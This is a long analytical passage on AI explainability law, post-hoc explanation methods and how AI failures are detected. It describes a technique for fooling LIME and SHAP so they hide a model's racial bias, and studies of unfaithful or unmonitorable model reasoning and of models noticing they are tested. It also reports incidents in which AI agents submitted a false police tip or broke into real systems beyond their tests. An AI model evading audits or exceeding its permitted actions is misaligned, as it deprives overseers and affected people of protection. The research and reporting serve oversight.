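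Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation, but want it to require the kind of reasons that people give each other. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that explains her decision better than a description of her brain would. For an algorithm, the equivalent would be a short account of the main factors behind a decision. They object to stricter demands. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to use AI that substantially affects someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". Such a rule could keep accurate systems out of medicine and finance while human experts continued to give partial reasons.

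Vredenburgh's argument also applies to human bureaucracies, such as the court that condemned Josef K., so this objection does not weaken it. The objection is more of a problem for laws that entitle Alice to an explanation from a machine but not from a loan officer who treats her the same way.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, defends demanding more transparency from AI than from people. Human minds are opaque, but they resemble one another and change slowly, so people know roughly how they go wrong. AI systems differ widely and change fast, and an opaque one might discriminate in ways nobody has seen before. Hill also appeals to the fear that AI could destroy humanity, without trying to show that the fear is justified. The point about unfamiliar mistakes is more persuasive, especially because a bank's model can repeat one mistake across every application. But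 it mainly supports stricter testing of AI systems, and telling Alice why the bank refused her is a poor substitute for that.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for decades without knowing why it works. The philosopher Alex John London argues from cases like these that accuracy should come before explanation in medicine. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) disputes this view but summarises the reasoning behind it, which is that hospitals will miss more diseases and order more unnecessary tests if they choose a less accurate system because doctors can explain it.

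Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on plausible explanations. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

A system that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a harder case for London. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the system to decide who needed intensive care might have sent them home. London answers that hospitals should use a system only for the exact task they have tested it on. That would be enough if the tests were good, but someone would have to notice that predicting deaths and choosing whom to treat are different tasks, which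 is easier with an understandable model.

The argument is also less convincing for loans. A drug trial can follow every patient, whereas a bank normally has no repayment records for the people it refuses. A doctor and patient also usually want the same outcome, but Alice and the bank may not. *“Just” Accuracy?*, a reply to London, argues that even in medicine, accuracy is not enough when hospitals divide scarce resources, because the patients who lose out have a claim to a fair procedure.

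Buijsman also challenges London on outcomes, because people using an accurate system do not necessarily make accurate decisions. In one experiment, people who judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time on their own. With help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they mostly kept their first answers when the system's answer differed. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters made worse decisions and put in less effort with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one.

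Neither experiment shows that explanations would have fixed the problem, and Buijsman accepts that the explanations now available often fall short. He concludes that a person should be able to explain the final decision. On this view, a bank employee could decide Alice's case on criteria the employee can state, and use an opaque model only to flag applications that deserve a second look.

### When a simpler model would do

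London's argument holds only if patients or borrowers have to give up accuracy to get an explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should use interpretable models, such as short scorecards, whose reasoning people can follow directly. Rudin thinks that adding explanations to a black box instead is likely to prolong bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, says it is unclear whether anyone ever needs a black box for a high-stakes decision, and that most people who use machine learning do not try to build an interpretable model.

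Zerilli and colleagues say that neural networks tend to outperform simpler methods, but Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Whether there is a trade-off probably depends on the data. A loan application consists largely of figures such as income and debt, which suit a simple model. It seems reasonable to expect Alice's bank to try a simple model, and to show how much accuracy it would lose by using it, before choosing a more opaque one.

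Rudin's reply does not cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because no interpretable model can do what they do. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, which may offer some insight, but Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* warns that future systems may reason in a form that people cannot read. A bank could partly avoid the problem by having a language model copy the figures from Alice's payslips and then using a scorecard to make the decision. An employee could check both steps. This would not work if the decision depended on a language model's opinion of her business plan.

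### What European law grants

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A company can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions.

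Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to explanation. It mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in Recital 71, an introductory passage that is not binding, so Wachter and colleagues denied that the law contained a binding right. Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, replied that the GDPR's right to meaningful information is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The EU's highest court largely agreed with Selbst and Powles in a 2025 ruling on credit scores and trade secrets.

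The word "solely" leaves a large gap in Article 22. If a bank employee seriously considers the model's recommendation and then refuses Alice, she may have no claim.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap, because it covers decisions that people make on the basis of an AI system's output. It has several conditions:

- The system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud, and Article 86 excludes systems that manage critical infrastructure.
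- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects.
- The person must believe that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Someone who meets these conditions can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But they have to ask, and other laws can restrict the right. Article 86 also does not require the bank to justify its lending rule or reconsider its decision.

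It is not entirely clear whether Alice could use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "digital omnibus" law. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the article that defines high-risk systems is in Chapter III, so a bank might argue that the right has no effect until the delayed rules begin. For now Alice would be safer relying on the GDPR. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists three amended regulations, and the GDPR is not among them.

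Even a clear right to an explanation may achieve little if people have to enforce it themselves. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale observe that individual privacy rights have placed an unreasonable burden on ordinary people, and warn that explanations may create an "illusion of remedy". They would pay more attention to other measures, such as impact assessments and agencies that act on users' behalf.

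### Colorado's change of course

Colorado has recently moved the other way. In 2024 it became the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, due to take effect in February 2026. The state postponed it to 30 June, and on 14 May, before it took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers in fields such as lending, housing and employment. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge from the AI company xAI delays it.

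The new law will require companies to tell people when they use such a tool and to give them a plain-language explanation, a chance to correct their data and meaningful human review (Particle.news, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*). But it drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026) and the requirement to carry out impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

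Other laws still prohibit discrimination in lending. But Colorado has kept the protections that help an individual challenge a decision and removed some that might have revealed a pattern across many applicants, such as a model overestimating women's risk of default.

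## Whether explanations of AI decisions are accurate and useful

Colorado and the EU have passed laws that require companies to explain certain AI decisions. Such an explanation protects Alice only if it correctly describes why the bank's model refused her and somebody can use it to find mistakes, and it can meet either condition without meeting the other.

### How LIME and SHAP work

When a model is too complex for anyone to follow, a company can use a post-hoc method to estimate how much each fact about an applicant affected the decision. Two of the most popular are LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Both can work without access to the model's internals, by running the model on altered versions of the applicant's data and recording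 how the score changes.

Suppose Alice's bank still scores applicants by income − 2 × debt, in thousands of pounds, but also subtracts 6 points if an applicant earns less than £35,000 and owes more than £9,000. Alice earns £30,000 and owes £10,000, so she now scores 30 − 20 − 6 = 4, and she needs 25.

LIME would explain her score in four steps:

1. A computer invents many applicants who differ a little from Alice.
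2. It runs the bank's model on each of them and records the scores.
3. It gives the most weight to the imaginary applicants who most resemble her.
4. It finds a simple formula that reproduces their scores as closely as possible. The numbers in that formula are the explanation.

In symbols, the computer looks for the simple formula g that minimises

Σ π(x′)(f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g)

where f is the bank's model, x′ is an imaginary applicant, π(x′) is how closely that applicant resembles Alice, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complicated formulas.

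If the imaginary applicants are all similar to Alice, they all lose the 6 points, and the computer will produce the formula income − 2 × debt − 6. An extra £1,000 of debt lowers the score by 2 points, while losing £1,000 of income lowers it by only 1, so debt looks like the bigger factor. The formula doesn't show that the 6 points depend on income and debt.

SHAP compares Alice with a reference applicant and divides the gap between their scores among the inputs. Say the reference is an average applicant who earns £40,000, owes £8,000 and scores 40 − 16 = 24. Alice's score is 20 points lower. The computer starts with the average applicant and swaps in Alice's figures one at a time, in every possible order:

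- If income changes first, the score falls from 24 to 14, and changing the debt then takes it to 4. Each change costs 10 points.
- If debt changes first, the score falls from 24 to 20, and changing the income then takes it to 4. Debt costs 4 points and income costs 16.

Averaging the two orders gives −13 for income and −7 for debt, which together account for the full 20 points. Averaging matters because the 6-point penalty appears only once both figures have changed, so using a single order would assign the whole penalty to whichever figure changed last. A real model may have too many inputs to try every order, so SHAP software often estimates the averages. It also usually compares the applicant with many others instead of one.

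### Why two methods can disagree

LIME makes debt look like the main reason Alice was refused, while SHAP points to income. Both calculations are correct. They differ because LIME measures how the score changes among people very like Alice, while SHAP measures how she compares with somebody else.

The choice of that other person can change the explanation. If the reference applicant earned £32,000 and owed £3,000, SHAP would give −2 for income and −20 for debt, so debt would become the main reason. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, concludes that all of them depend on assumptions of this kind. It proposes a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes such an explanation also reports its assumptions.

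Practitioners knew before 2025 that explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen this happen. One had seen two methods disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan refusal. The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

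More recent work has found other reasons why explanations disagree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied the same method, SHAP, to different types of model that made the same predictions, and the explanations still differed. Two banks could therefore make the same decision about every applicant but give Alice different reasons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that SHAP's results can depend on how a company represents its data, such as whether it records ages in years or in bands. It also notes that LIME's results can depend on which imaginary applicants the computer happens to generate.

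### Innocent explanations for a biased model

These disagreements can arise even when everyone involved is honest. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how a dishonest company could hide the way its model makes decisions. The researchers built a model that used only race to decide which of 6,172 defendants in Florida were likely to reoffend. LIME and SHAP test a model on imaginary people who often look unlike any real person, so the researchers made their model ignore race in those cases.

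In one explanation, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0, and a meaningless feature added by the researchers took its place. LIME ranked this feature first for every defendant in the test set, although the model was still judging all of them by race. SHAP was harder to fool, but it no longer ranked race first in 84% of cases. A similar model judged German loan applicants only by gender, but LIME ranked loan payments relative to income as the top reason for 91% of them.

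Researchers have since looked for methods that resist this trick, as in *SHLIME* (2025). *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) doubts that a complete fix is possible, because a method that uses only inputs and outputs will always lack information about how the model works. It recommends using models that people can read or inspecting the model's internals directly. Failing that, it says people should not treat an audit based on post-hoc explanations as a certificate of fairness.

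A company can also mislead people with true explanations. Several different changes would usually have got Alice the loan, and *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that a company can pick one that leaves out a sensitive characteristic such as gender.

None of this shows that banks are deceiving people in these ways. Ordinary applicants are probably at more risk from a careless choice of method, or a missing menu option like the ones at Earnest, than from fraud. But the possibility of such deception strengthens the case for outcome data, since a bank's approval figures would reveal a model that judged people only by gender, even if every refusal came with an innocent explanation.

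### A language model's written reasoning

LIME and SHAP were designed to explain models that turn a set of inputs into a score. A language model can write out its reasoning, but that text may not reflect what determined its answer.

Researchers often test whether a model's explanation is accurate by asking it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an earlier test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

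The exact rates are uncertain because Young found that three ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and planting a hint in a quiz is artificial. But the variation between models suggests that lawmakers cannot assume written reasoning is reliable in general. Young also searched for keywords that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a customer who saw only the answer would usually have missed the hint's influence.

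Written reasoning seems more trustworthy when a model needs it to solve the problem. Even then, readers may struggle to tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, interrupted small models at each step of a maths problem and had them finish it 50 times from that point. They counted a step as important if it made the original answer much more likely. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time made no difference, but the second time it found a wrong sign, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

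The two steps looked similar in the text. When Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text, the better models had some success but fell well short of what was possible. Someone investigating a bad decision could therefore read an entirely honest record and still blame the wrong step.

The newest models' reasoning may be harder to follow. Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team is now putting more effort into methods that examine what happens inside a model.

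### Reading a model from the inside

Between reading a prompt and producing an answer, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning activations into readable text. A second AI system is trained to write descriptions that contain enough information to reconstruct the original numbers.

Some of the results are useful. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark the descriptions suggested that Claude recognised it was being tested. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that agents with the descriptions did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed without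 seeing the model's training data.

But the descriptions are also a kind of post-hoc explanation, and *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) notes that they can leave things out or add plausible details that the activations do not support. They may also reveal less about the model than they appear to. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that someone could pass existing tests of these methods by reading only the conversation, and that the descriptions often contain information from the system writing them rather than from the model being described.

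Each describing system is built for one particular model, but *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that an auditor will more often receive a customised copy of the model. Training a new describing system for every copy would cost more than the audit. For now, the descriptions are best used as leads that investigators check in other ways.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

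Controlled experiments usually find that people who see accurate explanations of a model's recommendations accept more of the bad recommendations as well as more of the good ones. The explanations should help a loan officer, for example, accept more of the good recommendations and reject more of the bad ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Some answers, came with a paragraph of supporting detail. Such a paragraph is an explanation in the everyday sense, but it doesn't necessarily reflect how an AI system reached its answer.

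*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time by design, and half the participants also saw its reasons. The explanations improved decisions slightly, but only because people who saw them accepted more of the advice, most of which was right. The best-performing group judged 66.9% of the cars correctly, less than the 75% it would have achieved by always following the advice.

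The most encouraging result comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 experienced workers to look for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards. All of them saw an AI quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap that highlighted the suspicious part of the board. The heatmaps helped workers accept correct scores and overrule wrong ones. The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 US radiologists who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The radiologists' overall accuracy also improved, but they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes.

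| Experiment | Accepted correct AI advice (without → with explanation) | Overruled wrong AI advice (without → with explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Kim and colleagues) | 67.2% → 78.2% | 21.8% → 17.2% |
| Used cars (Mishra and colleagues) | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Circuit boards (Senoner and colleagues) | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Chest X-rays (Senoner and colleagues) | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |

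The drop in the used-car experiment is small enough that it could be due to chance. Still, explanations made people more likely to accept correct advice in all four cases, but better at catching errors in only one.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a plausible reason for the difference. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice on hard mazes but not on easy ones, because checking the explanation of a hard maze took much less effort than solving it. People also followed less wrong advice when explanations were easier to understand or correct answers paid more.

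A heatmap on a circuit board fits this account well, since a worker can look at the highlighted spot and see whether a component is missing, while a shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge. The account also fits another finding by Kim and colleagues. Three of Theta's explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and people were less likely to accept those answers. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

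Links to sources did more than explanations to keep people from accepting wrong answers. With links alone, people accepted 68.2% of Theta's wrong answers, compared with 78.2% when they saw only the answer. Adding an explanation to the links raised the figure to 76.9%. Only about a quarter of people clicked a link, so the effect of links might be larger if people had a stronger reason to check.

Explanations do not always make people too trusting. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), the explanations quoted evidence and described how it supported the AI's verdict, and people followed about as much wrong advice as they did without explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that people still rated the explanations as helpful. A regulator should therefore be wary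 of a company that defends its explanations with a customer survey.

Experience with AI may also affect how often explanations mislead people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations led people with no AI experience to switch to a wrong suggestion 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with some experience.

All these experiments tested people who were using an AI system's advice, so the results apply more to the loan officer than to Alice. Alice has a strong reason to look for mistakes and can easily check some of them, such as the wrong income on her file. The officer, however, might have to reassess the whole application to judge whether −13 points for income is reasonable.

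### What a law could require now

For a simple scoring model, a legislature could require exact reasons. If Alice's bank used the rule above as an open scorecard, it could tell her without LIME or SHAP that she lost 20 points for her debt and 6 for combining a low income with a high debt. If the bank ranks the reasons it gives her, the law should specify whom it must compare her with, so that it cannot choose the most convenient comparison. The law should also forbid staff to substitute another reason when the true one is missing from a menu. A regulator could check a sample of letters by rerunning the scorecard on the stored applications.

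Nobody can read reasons of that kind off a deep image classifier like the one that scored the X-rays. A law that required them would probably produce attractive heatmaps of unknown accuracy. It would make more sense to require a trial with the people who will use the system, including cases it gets wrong, and publication of both rates in the table above. On the evidence so far, Siemens could count its heatmaps as a safeguard against AI errors, but a hospital could not. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* says that laws requiring human oversight should also set the conditions for it to work, but that researchers don't yet know what those conditions are. Until they do, trials of each system would be a reasonable substitute. The law could also require companies that provide heatmaps to report the method and settings they used, as Sarpong and Commey recommend.

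A language-model agent may send emails, change files or spend money. Its written reasoning is not dependable enough to serve as the official explanation of those actions. A law could instead require the company to log what the agent read, which tools it used, what it changed and who approved it. Investigators can check most of those facts against other records. The law could also require an agent to link to the documents it relied on when it asks a person to approve something. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, links helped people reject wrong answers more than explanations did.

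The company should also keep the agent's written reasoning, because it may show investigators where to look. After any serious incident, it should keep a copy of the exact model involved. Methods for reading activations are improving quickly, so investigators may later learn things from the model that they cannot learn today.

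## How AI failures and harms are noticed

A saved copy of a model can help investigators only after somebody notices a problem. That person might be a user, an employee of the company that runs the system, an outside tester, a researcher with outcome data or a journalist. Lawmakers can also require companies to have their systems audited. There is some evidence on how well each of these ways of detecting failures works, and it gives little support to the idea that people usually notice when an AI system fails them.

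### Users who say nothing

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) looked for failures in 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found them in 62,557, or about 63%. They call a failure visible if the user reacts to it, for example by correcting the chatbot, repeating the request or getting annoyed. If the user gives no sign of a problem, the failure is invisible. In a mixed conversation, the user reacts to some failures but not others.

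| Type of failure | Conversations | Share of failed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | 5,557 | 9% |

A company that relied on its users to object would have had some warning in about a fifth of the failed conversations. In two out of five of those, it would have heard about only part of the problem.

The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user stops writing before getting what they came for. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a question the user did not ask. In a "confidence trap", it states something false with great certainty and the user accepts it. Each of these patterns was more common than all the visible failures combined.

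The headline figure may overstate how often users miss failures, because someone who leaves after a bad answer may know it was bad even though the log doesn't show it. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so never had a chance to object in writing. Among the longer conversations, the invisible share of failures drops to 50%, which is probably a better guide to how often people let a failure pass while they are still talking to the chatbot.

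An invisible failure is not always a harm. Silent mismatches were especially common in creative writing, and a user who asked for a sad poem and got a wistful one has lost very little. It would be worse if Alice asked a chatbot whether her bank had to explain its refusal, got a confident but wrong "no", and gave up. Potts and Sudhof did not follow users after their conversations ended, so their 79% figure cannot establish what share of *harms* go unnoticed.

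Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where many users are experts and can run the code to see whether it works. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people caught more errors when checking took less effort. Complaints are therefore a biased sample of failures. A company that fixed whatever its users complained about most would probably spend a lot of time on code and little on subjects where its users can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

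### AI annotators and old conversations

The conversations come from WildChat, a public dataset whose creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish what they wrote. They date from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were much weaker than current models. Potts and Sudhof used these old logs because they knew of no comparable public data from newer models. AI companies hold far more recent conversations but rarely let outsiders study them.

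Potts and Sudhof each reviewed 100 conversations by hand to work out their categories. They found that judging a single conversation properly could require extensive research, because users asked about complicated code or obscure pop culture, or switched between languages. They therefore had AI models tag each conversation with up to 63 signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or frustration from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of the tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and, if so, what type.

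In a check on 10,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude's judgements about 94% of the time. This figure is somewhat inflated because both models read the same summaries. When they worked from the conversations alone, agreement fell to 86%. Some of the underlying tags were less reliable. On whether a conversation contained a factual error, the models had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.49. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement.) The models could also agree and both be wrong, so the true failure rate could be some way from 63%. The finding that most failures pass without comment is more secure, since only a very large error could reverse it.

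To test whether better models have the same problem, Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 conversations with only one user message and had four newer models answer the same messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but that was almost inevitable because no user read the new answers and could object to them.

The rerun is decent evidence that newer models fail less often, although Claude Opus 4.6 graded its own answers along with the others. It cannot show whether users now catch a larger or smaller share of the remaining failures. The share might well be smaller, since people have less reason to check a chatbot that is usually right.

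### The operator who reads the output

Companies can monitor their own systems instead of waiting for users to complain. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes the monitoring of one AI agent, a personal assistant that Wu built and owns. The agent runs about 40 scheduled jobs, many of which use language models to write digests and analyses that it sends to Wu through a messaging app.

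Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, the assistant had 22 failures that persisted while all of its automatic indicators showed no problem. These indicators included more than 4,000 software tests and a daily audit with hundreds of further checks. People caught about 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant had sent and noticing that something seemed wrong, such as a digest that looked shallow or a previous day's analysis that had never arrived. By then, the failures had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days.

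One of them started with a malformed character in some text that the assistant had collected from the web:

1. The character cut short a request to a language model, so the request failed and produced an error message.
2. A logging mistake stored the error message in the place reserved for the day's findings.
3. Another language model, whose job was to look for themes in those findings, wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face.
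4. The assistant sent the analysis to Wu as a routine report.

There was no such crisis at the time, although OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face that July. Conventional software that receives bad data often stops or displays an error, so somebody can see that there is a problem. A language model can turn the same data into a well-written report, a kind of failure Wu calls "fail-plausible".

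The 60-day failure was less dramatic but in some ways more worrying. The assistant's backups were failing because the operating system had denied the assistant access to a disk. The operating system was also blocking the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned nothing, and the assistant recorded the empty results as normal. On another occasion, Wu discovered that 67 of the automatic checks had been running empty code for months and had passed every time.

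Wu later reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught them. Those checks would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. Checks that Wu added after the incidents would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15. Automatic checks seem to be good at catching failures that somebody has already thought of.

This is a study of one system by its owner, with help from Claude, which also drafted the paper. Wu counted only failures that the tests missed, so the study cannot show how many the tests stopped. It also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet. Wu concedes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. Someone who reads the same digest every day knows what it should look like, but Alice gets one letter from her bank and has nothing to compare it with.

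Even so, the study shows how a transparency mandate could require the wrong information. If a law had required Wu to publish the automatic check results, they would have looked good throughout most of these failures. A regulator would have learned more from a sample of the assistant's messages.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to remember someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and it asked the police to get in touch. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but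 they did not prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. On 9 October it published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described the tip and other things Claude had done on real websites. The police had not known about the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that they then searched the website's records and found it, marked as spam and never forwarded. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

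The police already had the trace in their files, but nobody had looked at it. A detective who did would have seen a vague message from a member of the public, with no sign that an AI system had written it. Anthropic was probably the only organisation that could make the connection, because it held the record of what Claude had been doing.

The tip was a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It could have sent detectives after an innocent person or raised a family's hopes. Whatever marked it as spam prevented that, but also removed the best chance that the police would notice something odd and start asking questions. In many near misses, whatever stops the harm may also hide the failure.

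Detection led to correction in this case. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic also said that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police confirmed that no detective had received the tip. But Anthropic's report does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so for most of the other cases the public has only the company's assessment.

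### Searching millions of transcripts

Anthropic had learned earlier in the year that a company can easily miss incidents in its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did.

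The search missed some of the relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. METR deserves some of the credit for the discovery, because the staff were preparing the files for an outside reader.

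Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

One person reading a transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read all 9.2 million transcripts. An operator of this size therefore has to rely on AI to detect AI failures, and in this case the same company made both the models doing the checking and the models being checked. The scan found all four known incidents, which is reassuring, but Anthropic already knew what those looked like, so the result is weaker evidence that the scan would find kinds of failure nobody had thought to search for.

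The case also shows the limits of a duty to keep records. Records make later detection possible, but someone still has to search them for the right thing. The January transcripts existed for about seven months before anyone at Anthropic recognised what was in them.

### Outside testers

Governments and independent groups can also test models. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report on tests in which it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of the 43 test runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

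An outside tester has some advantages because it chooses the conditions, keeps a full record and has no product to sell. In this case, the institute made its findings public more than two months before Anthropic published its own analysis of them.

But the 21% is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. Testers often want such conditions because they want to find out what a model can do. In this case, the test itself also caused the unwanted effects, and the institute no longer enables internet access by default.

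Outside tests also reveal only what the testers look for or happen to notice. A cybersecurity test will not show whether a model gives worse financial advice to women. And a test of the model alone can miss problems caused by how a bank or hospital uses it.

### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

Some harms become visible only when a researcher compares many people. US health systems use commercial scores to choose which patients with complex needs get extra help, such as more attention from nurses. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used score and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

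The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost, without using race. Its makers treated cost as a stand-in for need, since sicker patients usually need more treatment. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the score rated them as healthier than they were.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those the score selected for extra help. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise that share to 46.5%.

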